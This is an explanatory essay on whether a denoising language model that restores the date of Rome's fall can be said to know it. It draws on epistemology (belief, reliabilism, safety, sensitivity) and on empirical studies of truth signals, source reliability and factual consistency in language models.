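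Some evidence for the mechanism comes from more realistic settings. Small models trained on pairs of natural-language statements went through the same two stages when both statements in a pair were true or both were false. In Llama 3 8B, which was trained in the ordinary way, the probability of a correct answer was 4.55 times lower after false sentences than after true ones. A simple classifier applied to the model's middle and late layers could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the direction of the true statements, correct answers tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

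Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks an event that the text presents as not having happened, so a true sentence, such as "The two sides did not sign the treaty", can contain one.

The theory is hard to apply to a restored date, because a model that recognises 2020 as false may treat it as a sign of an unreliable writer and predict more errors instead of correcting it. One could test this by placing the claim about Rome among other false claims and then among true ones. If the model restored 476 less often among the false ones, the claim's frequency couldn't explain the difference, because it would be the same in both cases.

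DiffuTruth is poorly suited to testing for this signal because Gautam and colleagues trained its denoiser only on supported claims, which corresponds to ρ = 1. In the toy world, no truth signal emerged at that setting once all parts of the model could learn. Any such signal in DiffuTruth would probably have come from BERT's earlier training.

### Learning which sources are reliable

An older idea is that models learn about truth by learning about speakers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups them into a "persona". They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge,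 and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human raters. Training on false answers reduced the automatic judge's figure to 9.8%. Since the test questions concerned other facts, the training had probably changed which kind of speaker the model imitated. It may also have taught the model to answer "no" by habit, which is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, the improvement was within the margin of error.

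Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by invented speakers, some mostly right and others mostly wrong. When the speakers who were right about one operation were also right about the others, the model extended a speaker's truthfulness to an operation it had never seen that speaker use. The model failed to do this when each speaker was right about different operations. Its internal numbers contained both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker it was imitating. A model that returns a false date might likewise contain the true one.

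But in this experiment, a random draw determined which meaning of each operation counted as true. The consistently wrong speakers agreed with each other as much as the truthful ones did, so the model could learn which speakers agreed without learning which were right.

Models can also learn to rely more on one source than on another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a model definitions that matched made-up names to famous people, each introduced by one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the rest of the training text, while those with the second tag never did. When the model was then given new definitions, it made more use of those with the reliable tag, although both tags were equally frequent. The effect was small, and in one test the model did better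 with a new tag than with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with both versions equally common. The model favoured the birth date from newspaper-style text over the one from novel-style text in 80.1% of cases. Across all five kinds of fact, including birthplace and employer, the figure was 63.9%. Because the people were fictional, neither version was true, so this was a preference for a type of source.

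To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented newspapers and varied how often other texts agreed with them. The model came to favour newspapers that agreed with the majority, even on claims about new people where the two versions were equally common. When both groups of newspapers had equal support, it showed almost no preference. Frequency therefore still matters indirectly, since a source counts as reliable if it usually agrees with most other texts.

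This could still help a model identify a true claim that is rare. In the example of the town charter, a model might favour the archivist's 1321 if the archivist's other statements agreed with most of its training data, whereas a simple count of claims would favour the more common 1312. People often judge unfamiliar sources in much the same way.

Repetition may still outweigh such a preference. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting tables of fictional facts with named sources. Most favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. When two users endorsed a single table, the models generally still favoured the government's, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of sources.

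These sources were in the prompt, not in the training text. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79.2% in one small model by training it further and instructing it to consider the sources. Without a similar correction, a model that had learned to rely on archivists might still return 1312 because so many pages repeat it.

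## What it would take for the model to know the restored claim

The argument's fourth premise is that a state like the one behind a restoration, used in that way, is knowledge. Most definitions of knowledge require a true belief plus some condition that excludes lucky guesses. So the premise could be false because the model has no belief about Rome, or because its belief is true only by luck.

### Whether the model has a belief about Rome

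A denoiser that answers 476 is wrong about what the original sentence said, though right about Rome.

Fierro and colleagues define belief in a language model as high confidence in a claim relative to its alternatives. In the invented example with four dates, the posterior probability was highest for 476 under heavy noise but for 2020 under light noise. If the posterior were the model's belief about Rome, anyone could change that belief by adjusting the noise. The belief would have to be in the prior, which the noise doesn't change. But the prior only gives the probability that a text contains a certain sentence, and Shanahan objects that this differs from confidence in what the sentence states.

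Philosophers have faced a similar question about human minds. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls mental states subdoxastic if they help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. For example, people can tell at once whether a new sentence in their own language is grammatical. Their brains presumably store information about the language's grammar, but they can't state the rules.

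According to Stich, beliefs have two properties that these states lack. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs and assent to them when asked. Beliefs also combine with almost any other beliefs to produce new ones, which he calls inferential integration. Suppose your brain stores a grammatical rule, and you come to believe that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't combine with your new belief. A linguist who explicitly believed that English has the rule would draw the conclusion.

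One could test a model similarly by telling it that a certain coin is a forgery if the western empire fell in 476, then checking whether it treats the coin as a forgery. DiffuTruth's denoiser learned to rebuild short claims and has no obvious way to draw that inference. It may produce the date only where a damaged sentence needs one, in which case its stored date would be subdoxastic. A large chat model can often draw such inferences and can assent to the claim when a user asks, so it is a better candidate for having beliefs. Whether it is conscious is a separate question that no result about dates could settle.

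Stich says we might count a state as a belief if some mechanism actively blocked the person's access to it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's prior can hide an answer the model has worked out correctly. If a prior also hid a stored date that the model could otherwise use in ordinary inferences, the model's failure to state the date wouldn't show that it lacked the belief.

Gilbert Harman, whose view Stich criticises, counted many more states as beliefs. He argued that people use cues such as overlapping surfaces to infer how far away objects are, and that they believe whatever they use in an inference, so even the stimulation of the retina counts as a belief. Stich grants that inference may begin at such an early stage of perception but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, a denoiser could infer a date from the words around it without believing anything.

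Not everyone accepts inferential integration as the mark of belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, that their other states are more sophisticated, and that both kinds meet such criteria only imperfectly. If human beliefs are only partly integrated, it would be unfair to require full integration of a model. But if a model produces a date only when a sentence has a damaged place for it, the date falls well short of partial integration.

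### Standards for beliefs inside a model

A researcher can learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks claims as true or false. They give four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

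- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of the claims it marks as true should be true. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why the model performs well, and mostly false ones wouldn't.
- Coherence: the marks should be logically consistent and survive rephrasing. A model that marks "Rome fell in 476" as true should mark "Rome did not fall in 476" as false.
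- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the marks in the same way for different subjects, such as dates, cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the marks when it decides what to write. If researchers altered the representation so that it marked "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

A restored date is evidence of accuracy on one claim, and even a full count of DiffuTruth's restorations would not test the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that read a model's internal numbers and could tell true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that coincided with truth on the original list. Any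 list of settled facts will have this problem, because the facts on it are also widely believed and easy to verify online, as is the date 476.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, which would require only that a model's beliefs be well supported by its training text. But whoever chose the text could give the model terrible beliefs, like the demon Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. They kept accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success, though they allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially written text.

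### Reliable processes

If the model has a true belief about Rome, something more is needed to make that belief knowledge. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argues that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, a man learns from a fraudulent logic teacher that any claim made up of at least 40 alternatives is very probably true. He believes such a claim for that reason, without noticing that one of the alternatives is "I exist". His belief can't be false, but it is unjustified because bad reasoning caused it. Similarly, the model could believe the correct date, 476, without knowing it.

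Goldman also leaves open whether a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it. This helps the defender of the argument, because a small denoiser can't give reasons for anything.

Goldman's approach is called process reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives its simplest form as a theory of knowledge: someone knows a claim if and only if they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. A reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs.

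Whether the process that restores 476 is reliable depends on how one describes it. If the process is answering factual questions from memory, it often fails, especially for facts that few training documents mention, as Kandpal and colleagues showed. If it is giving the dates of the most famous events in European history, it is probably right much more often, and if it is giving the date of Rome's fall, it may be right every time. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, lists it among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory. It is particularly awkward here because one can get almost any verdict by choosing the description.

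Another of the three problems concerns someone who forms true beliefs through clairvoyance. Many philosophers would say these beliefs are unjustified even though the clairvoyance is reliable. The usual explanation is that the person has no reason to trust it. A denoiser with no information about its own record is in much the same position.

Reliability without belief isn't knowledge either. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. He meant the comparison to clarify human knowledge, but a thermometer has no beliefs and doesn't know the temperature. If the denoiser's date is subdoxastic, the denoiser may be more like the thermometer than like the person reading it.

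### Conditions that exclude luck

A generally reliable process can still produce a true belief by luck. Several philosophers have therefore proposed conditions for knowledge that link the belief to the fact.

The best-known condition is sensitivity, which philosophers associate mainly with Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In the simple version that Becker and Black give, a person knows a claim only if they would not have believed it if it had been false. To apply this, we imagine the smallest change to the world that would make the claim false. Suppose the last western emperor had lost his throne in 477. Chroniclers would have recorded that year, historians would have repeated it, and a model trained on their books would return it. The model's belief that he lost the throne in 476 is therefore sensitive.

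Nozick added that the method of forming the belief must stay the same. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, his family would tell her he was well to spare her worry. She would then still believe it, but not by looking at him, so the case doesn't show that she lacks knowledge when she sees him.

He also required the reverse, that a person who uses the method should believe the claim if it is true. A denoiser may fail this condition, because it copies 2020 when the noise is light. Its defenders could reply that copying the sentence is a different method, because light noise leaves the model nothing to work out about Rome.

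Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard are the main defenders of a different condition, safety. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have gone wrong by forming beliefs in the same way. It must be true in nearly all situations much like the actual one, whereas sensitivity depends on the nearest situation in which the claim is false, however remote.

Whether a restoration is safe can depend on a setting that has nothing to do with history. In the heavy-noise example, a program that samples from the posterior sometimes returns 410, so even when its answer is correct, it could fairly easily have been wrong. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 reduces that error to about one run in 1,000, and a program that always picks the most probable date never makes it. It would be odd if lowering a model's temperature gave it knowledge of Roman history. This is a reason to assess the stored probabilities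 rather than a single output, though it may also be a reason to doubt that a single output expresses a belief.

Fred Dretske's condition, from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is stricter. For him, a person knows something if information that it is so causes the belief. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal, the probability that it is the case is 1:

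P(claim is true | signal, what the receiver already knows) = 1

Dretske required a probability of 1 because any lower probability shrinks as information passes through more steps. If each of five independent steps preserves a date correctly with a probability of 0.95, the date survives all five with a probability of only about 0.77. The date of Rome's fall has passed from witnesses to chroniclers, copyists, historians and websites before any model trains on it. If a copyist's error counts as a real possibility, the model doesn't know the date, and neither does almost anyone else. Dretske avoided this result by treating some conditions of the channel as fixed. If we assume that historians have kept the record accurate, the model can meet his condition too.

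### A misinformed twin and a lucky one

We could train a second denoiser in the same way on the same text, but with every statement that dates the fall of Rome to 476 changed to say 410. Given "The Roman Empire fell in 2020", it would return 410 with the same probability as the original returns 476, because the numbers in Bayes' rule would be the same. Gautam and colleagues describe a true claim as "a probability peak in the world-model of the generator", but in the second denoiser that description would fit a false claim equally well.

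Nozick has this possibility in mind when he says that intermediate links connect a belief with a fact, and that those links can produce the belief without the fact. The twin doesn't know when Rome fell, because its date is wrong. But it corrects claims as readily as the model does, so readiness to correct a claim is no sign of knowledge.

Suppose a second twin is trained on texts forged by someone who draws a year at random and substitutes it for the date of Rome's fall in every text, and the draw happens to produce 476. The forged texts are identical to the originals, so a twin trained with the same settings as the ordinary model would end up with the same parameters.

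| Condition | Ordinary model | Misinformed twin | Lucky twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restored date is true | Yes | No | Yes |
| The process is reliable over many claims | Perhaps, for well-documented facts | The same | The same |
| Sensitivity | Met | Failed | Failed |
| Safety, if the model picks the most probable date | Met | Failed | Failed |
| Information, if the historical record is taken as sound | Met | Failed | Failed |

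The lucky twin would have returned 476 whatever had happened to the last emperor, and it could easily have returned another year. Most people would say it doesn't know the date. It is hard to reach that verdict with simple reliabilism, because the twin's process is as reliable over other claims as the ordinary model's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the case in question. The twin's process is globally reliable but not locally reliable, and Goldman's later theory of knowledge required both.

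If sensitivity, safety or information is necessary for knowledge, two models with the same parameters can differ in what they know, so no experiment on a model alone could establish the fourth premise. One would also have to find out how the claims in its training text came to be there.

Writers in many languages and centuries would all have had to make the same mistake for 410 to dominate the training text as the date of Rome's fall. The misinformed twin is therefore a remote possibility, and remote possibilities of error don't make a belief unsafe.

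Other claims are less secure. Suppose that, in the imagined case of the town charter, the early website had correctly printed 1321 and later pages had copied the date. A model would learn 1321, and its belief would be sensitive, since the website would have printed 1322 if the charter had been granted that year. But a single typing error could have given the model a false date, so the belief may not be safe. The model would restore 1321 as confidently as it restores 476, but on this account it might know only that 476 is correct.

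### Lottery tickets and newspapers

Safety and sensitivity are also attempts to solve a puzzle about statistical evidence. Suppose you hold one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery. The organisers have drawn the winner but haven't announced it. The probability that your ticket lost is 99.9%, but most philosophers would say you don't know that it lost. If you then read the winning number in a newspaper, you do know, even if the paper misprints one number in 500, which makes it less reliable than the odds.

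Sensitivity offers an explanation. If your ticket had won, the odds would have been the same, so you would still have believed it had lost, but the newspaper would have printed your number. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a related account, on which a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that wouldn't have existed had the belief been false. It says this account handles lottery problems.

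A denoiser works with probabilities, and for some of what it does, this puts it in the position of the ticket holder. Suppose the model rejects 2020 only because sentences about the end of old empires rarely contain recent years. That is evidence about old empires in general, so the model would reject a recent year no matter when the particular empire ended. The Ethiopian Empire, for example, dates from the thirteenth century and ended in 1974. A model relying on the generalisation could easily "correct" 1974 to a much earlier year.

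The evidence for 476 is different because it comes from sentences about this particular event, most of which would have given another year if the event had happened in another year. The model combines these sentences by something like counting, but they are more like newspaper reports than tickets. Whether the model knows the date therefore depends on whether that output is the most probable one because of records of the event or because of a pattern that would have been the same without it.

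### Learning dates from books

Defenders of the argument can accept everything the previous sections said about frequency and still conclude that the model knows the date.

People learn the date from teachers and textbooks, and would have learned 410 if the books had given that date. A child whose schoolbooks all contained the wrong date would be a human version of the misinformed twin, and would correct 2020 to 410 with complete confidence. Nobody thinks this possibility shows that other children don't know the date. If depending on what most texts say ruled out knowledge, people would know very little history or geography, and not much science outside their own field.

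The defender can add that following the majority is often a sensible method. Suppose 11 writers each choose between two dates, and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time, so a reader who follows it does better than one who relies on a single writer. Writers mostly agree on 476 because of what happened in that year. The answer of a learner who follows their agreement therefore depends on the event, even if the learner only counts.

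This reply succeeds against the claim that dependence on frequency by itself rules out knowledge. The schoolchild and the model fare the same under both the sensitivity and safety conditions, and neither condition concerns how the learner combines its sources. The reply is a weaker argument that the model does know, because the two cases differ in ways that matter for other claims.

If ten of the 11 writers had copied the first, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. A reader who discovers the copying can count the copies as one source. Language models seem worse at this, since the ones Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested gave too much weight to a repeated table. Repetition sways people too, but they can correct for it once someone points it out.

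Readers also usually know whether they are reading a history or a novel, while training rewards a denoiser equally for recovering either. The experiments on source reliability showed that models can learn to rely on some kinds of text more than others, so the difference between readers and models here is one of degree.

The clearest difference is that a person who learns that 1312 was a misprint can drop the date for good. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard language model can take in new information during a conversation but doesn't retain it afterwards. A user could get such a model to say that the charter dates from 1321, and it might still give 1312 to the next person who asked. DiffuTruth can't be corrected even temporarily, since its only input is the claim. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that it can't verify claims about events after its training. BERT dates from 2018,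 so a denoiser built on it might well change "Charles III is the king of the United Kingdom" into a claim about Elizabeth II.

For 476, these differences may not matter much, because the date won't change and the many sources mostly agree. A schoolchild who learned the date and never thought about it again would still know it. But the schoolchild clearly has a belief about the date, and the denoiser may not.

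### Two human comparisons

People also restore missing speech sounds. In 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren recorded a sentence containing the word "legislatures" and replaced an "s" in that word with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said that no speech sound was missing, and the other identified the wrong sound as missing. When Warren left a silent gap instead of a cough, listeners noticed it.

Knowing the word "legislatures" helped the listeners hear the missing "s". But the recording had no "s" at that point, so they didn't know that it contained one. They would presumably have heard an "s" even if the speaker had stumbled there. Their restoration shows a strong and usually correct expectation about speech. A denoiser that restores 476 likewise shows a strong expectation about sentences. Whether that expectation amounts to knowledge depends on facts that the restoration doesn't reveal,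 such as where the expectation came from.

The comparison isn't exact, because Warren's listeners restored what the speaker had said, while the denoiser replaces the sentence's claim with a different one. The denoiser is more like a proofreader who reads "recieve" as "receive" without noticing the error.

People can also know a fact and fail to make the correction. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the story is about Noah. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, people noticed the error.

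If a person can know about Noah and still miss the error in "Moses", a model could have the right date and still leave a wrong one uncorrected, most likely when the wrong date is plausible. In a sentence about the fall of Rome, 410 would be a plausible error, rather like "Moses", while 2020 would be an obvious one, more like "Nixon". Leaving an error in place is also more excusable for a denoiser than for the people in this experiment, because its task is to return the original sentence, including any errors.

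Correcting a false claim is therefore not sufficient for knowing the truth, since the misinformed twin does it without knowing. It isn't necessary either, because the people who answered "two" knew the truth but didn't make the correction.

### Who attributes knowledge to language models

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have made perhaps the boldest claims for language models. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" holds that ChatGPT is a cognitive agent on a par with humans and "can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things", according to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which quotes their 2025 book. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots this way, by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities at once. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* calls their programme interesting and important but is more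 cautious, noting that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human.

Even if one accepts the thesis for ChatGPT, it doesn't extend easily to DiffuTruth's denoiser. The denoiser rebuilds short sentences, and we can explain how it does this without attributing desires or curiosity to it. On a holistic view of this kind, a system has attitudes only in combination with one another, which would seem to count against the denoiser knowing a single date in isolation.

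Shanahan is the best-known critic of such attributions, but his position is narrower than many readers have assumed. He wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything", because at a fundamental level all it does is predict sequences. A bare model, in his sense, is the mathematical function that turns a string of tokens into probabilities for the next one, not the larger systems built around it. In a 2024 reply, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he notes that people have more than once taken him for a reductionist, and he regrets having written that tasks requiring intelligence can be "reduced to" predicting tokens. He would now say "cast as".

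Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from prediction confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them leave descendants. A model might likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) observes that one could equally say a model only crunches numbers. Anyone who finds it more informative to say that the model predicts words has already accepted a higher level of description, and may have reason to accept a still higher one. *Large Language Models* (2023) warns that "underclaiming" of this sort overlooks the complexity of what models store as they learn to predict.

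These replies apply equally to denoisers, which are trained to recover text instead of continuing it. They show that such training doesn't rule out tracking truth, but they don't show that any model tracks it. Herrmann and Levinstein call truth-tracking a live hypothesis and accept that models may have nothing that meets their standards.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object on different grounds. They argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, so their false statements are better described as bullshit than as lies or hallucinations. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who says, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a bullshitter might not deceive us about the facts at all but always tries to deceive us about what he is up to. Trying to deceive seems to require intentions, and Hicks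 and colleagues are not confident that chatbots have any. They distinguish two senses of "bullshit" and claim only that chatbots clearly fit at least one.

Indifference to truth doesn't rule out knowledge. An advertising writer can know that a slogan is true without caring whether it is. So a model could be a bullshitter in this sense and also know when Rome fell, unless knowledge requires an interest in truth.

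On the virtue account of knowledge, which Fierro and colleagues take from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a true belief is knowledge only if the believer reached it by aiming at the truth. In their version for language models, truthfulness must be the only motivation for the belief. Of the five definitions in their survey, this one had the most support among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed, the same share as for justified true belief. Of the philosophers, 60% disagreed with a more practical definition, on which knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

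The survey suggests that some people who doubt that present models know things still think models could in principle. When Fierro and colleagues asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. In both groups, fewer people thought that models know things now.

It is hard to say what aiming at the truth would mean for a denoiser. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a claim to the training texts that contain it and then checking whether the model distinguishes reliable texts from unreliable ones, perhaps with a probe. For the Rome date, this would require showing that the model returns 476 partly because historians give that date, and that equally many statements of it in unreliable texts would have had less effect.

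## Whether the restored fact holds up in other questions and in use

A restored date alone can't show whether the model has a belief about Rome or only a tendency to complete one kind of sentence. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of uniformity and use, a model with the belief should also mark 2020 as an error in a sentence that nobody asks it to rebuild, answer other questions about the same event consistently, and rely on the date in choices that depend on it. Researchers have run all three kinds of test, but on other models and other facts, so the results apply to the Rome example only by analogy.

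### Finding the wrong word

Masking models learn to fill blanks, and their training normally ignores what they predict for visible words. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether such models can still tell a wrong visible word from a right one. They used computer programs because these can be run to check whether they work. In each program they replaced one to five tokens with others of the same type, and they kept the altered version only if it failed its tests. In one example, they changed a 2 to a 0 in a function that checks for prime numbers. A wrong date in a fluent sentence is more like this kind of error than like the random damage that self-correction passes mostly repair.

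They then recorded the probability each model gave to every visible token at its position. If a model recognises the error, it should give the wrong token the lowest probability. The table shows the results for programs with one wrong token.

| Model | Average probability of right tokens minus that of wrong ones | Wrong token is the least probable | Wrong token is among the five least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
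| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% |

All three models assigned lower probability on average to the wrong tokens than to the correct ones, so they were sensitive to the errors to some degree. But they rarely ranked the error lowest. Dream-7B did so least often, despite having the largest average difference, because it often gave some correct token an even lower probability.

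A low probability is a poor sign that a word is false, because a correct word can be improbable when other words would fit as well. In "The Roman Empire fell in 476", the model might give "fell" a lower probability than the date because it could also have used "ended" or "collapsed".

The models could nevertheless repair many errors. Zhang and colleagues had them blank out every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and fill the gaps again. After one round, 77.6% of Dream-7B's programs with a single error passed their tests, even though the model had given the error the lowest probability in only 9.4% of cases. Blanking out every doubtful token usually removed the error along with correct tokens. After four rounds, Dream-7B's success rate had fallen to 73.2%, while Open-dCoder's had risen from 14.3% to 25.1%.

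A model can therefore correct a mistake without having identified it, so a restored date is weak evidence that the model recognised 2020 as wrong. The programs were also an easier test than the date in one respect, because the function's description stayed visible. A model could often work out the right token from the surrounding text, whereas it would need to have stored the date of Rome's fall.

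Different training can improve a model's recognition of errors. Zhang and colleagues trained Open-dCoder further on programs in which they had replaced a tenth of the visible tokens with random wrong ones, and they scored its predictions at those positions as well as at the blanks. It then detected errors more often than a copy given the same amount of ordinary masking training. The advantage shrank but remained when the wrong tokens were plausible according to the original model. Such errors are harder to detect and more relevant to dates.

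### Judging a claim outright

Researchers can also ask a diffusion model directly whether a claim is true. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA-8B 500 claims that had circulated on the web, each with evidence written as questions and answers. The model had to label each claim "True" or "False" and write a short justification. When the prompt asked for the label first, LLaDA-8B labeled 86.2% of the claims correctly, compared with 69.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary next-word model of the same size.

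This supports the argument from the Rome example, because it shows that a denoiser can do more with a claim than rebuild it. But the evidence was in the prompt, so the test measured the model's reading more than its stored knowledge.

LLaDA usually settled on a label within the first few denoising steps, before it had written most of the justification. Devasier tried to make it reason first by blocking the label until a given share of the justification was complete. Accuracy was 86.6% with a quarter of the justification written, 79.2% with half, and 71.9% with nine-tenths. The model often had the right label early and changed it as errors accumulated in its justification.

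In another test, Devasier fixed the wrong label in place and let the model write the justification around it. According to a second language model that classified the results, LLaDA contradicted the label in 44% of cases and defended it or otherwise failed in 56%. One claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. Given the label "False", LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on 26 September. The evidence contained no dates. Donald Trump announced her nomination on 26 September, so the model may have picked another date that often appears with her name.

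Here the model replaced a true date with a false one because the false one suited the text around it. It might also restore a true date because that date suits the text. One could test this by putting the sentence about Rome next to the label "True" and then "False", and checking whether the model restores 476 both times. If the label changes the date, the model is fitting the date to its context and has no stable belief about it. Devasier's results come from single runs of one model, so it is unclear how common this behaviour is.

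### Producing, affirming and denying

People can often recognise a name that they can't recall, and language models show a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap develops by teaching 150 invented facts to open models from four families, in two sizes each. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers gave the models ten differently worded statements of each fact, then asked them to produce the answer, to confirm it when it was proposed, and to reject a wrong one.

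In every family, the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right one. At some points in training, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost no correct ones. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce correct answers collapsed, while the ability to judge answers declined more slowly.

This somewhat favours the defender. Restoring a date that the noise has hidden is closer to producing an answer than to judging one, so a model that restores 476 can probably already recognise the date.

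A third experiment gave contrary evidence. After the models had learned a fact, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every statement of it and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new statements contained no indication that the old answer was wrong.

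In the imagined case of the town charter, a model trained first on the date 1312 and later on many corrected pages might restore 1321 every time and still accept 1312 when someone proposed it. It would be hard to say which year the model believed, since it would have high confidence in both and they can't both be right.

Commercial models show signs of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a given week. The models rejected a song less often if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten. Correcting 2020 to 476 doesn't test whether a denoiser can make the same kind of distinction, as it must when the false date is 410 or 480.

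For less well-documented facts, the answer also depends on how one asks. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for only 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When someone proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If its judgements of a right and a wrong score for the same game are independent, it would accept only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. So in more than a quarter of cases, its judgements wouldn't settle which score is right.

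### The same fact on other dates

A model that knows when something was true should also give sensible answers about the years before and after. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this on 600 well-known facts that held for a limited period, such as that Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. For each fact, they put the same question with different dates and checked whether

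P(answer | question with a correct date) > P(answer | question with a wrong date)

For example, "Barack Obama" should be a more probable answer to "In 2012, who was the president of the USA?" than to the same question about 2021. Each fact had 638 such comparisons on average and counted as robustly known only if the model got all of them right.

Models with 8 billion parameters or more got about 90% of the comparisons right, but the share of facts they knew robustly was much lower. For Llama 3.1-70B, Ammar Khodja and colleagues report a share of 26% in their introduction and about 23% in their results when they combine dates given as years, months and days.

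The contrast is partly due to the strict standard, under which one error in several hundred comparisons fails a fact. If a model had an independent 90% chance of winning each comparison, it would almost never win all 638. Llama did so for about a quarter of the facts, so its errors were concentrated on the others.

The models gave the answer its highest probability around the dates when the fact began or ceased to be true. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that training texts mention those dates most often. If so, a date just after a president left office could score higher than one in the middle of the term, because many articles report the departure. Such an error is what one would expect from a model that tracks which names and dates occur together.

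The models also did better with years than with months or days. This is incoherent, because a fact that holds throughout 2012 also holds in May 2012. Using the question format that chat models are trained on didn't fix the problem, and neither did adding worked examples.

A model that has restored 476 as the date of the fall of Rome should assign a higher probability to a western emperor as the answer to "Who ruled in Ravenna?" for 470 than for 490. If it doesn't, it may have stored the date only as part of a phrase about the fall, with no connection to what else it has stored about the period. The models in this study are all from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones did better, so the 26% figure is weak evidence about the best current systems. It is stronger evidence about small models such as the one in DiffuTruth.

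### A stated year and an implied year

Even when a model's answers agree, they may not come from the same stored information. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as current. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it the words "In 1995 there", varying the year, and looked at the next verb. A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, and one that continues with "will" treats it as future. The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

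In unaltered chat models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data, so each model might seem to have a single, consistent view of the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by trying to change the year and checking whether both answers changed.

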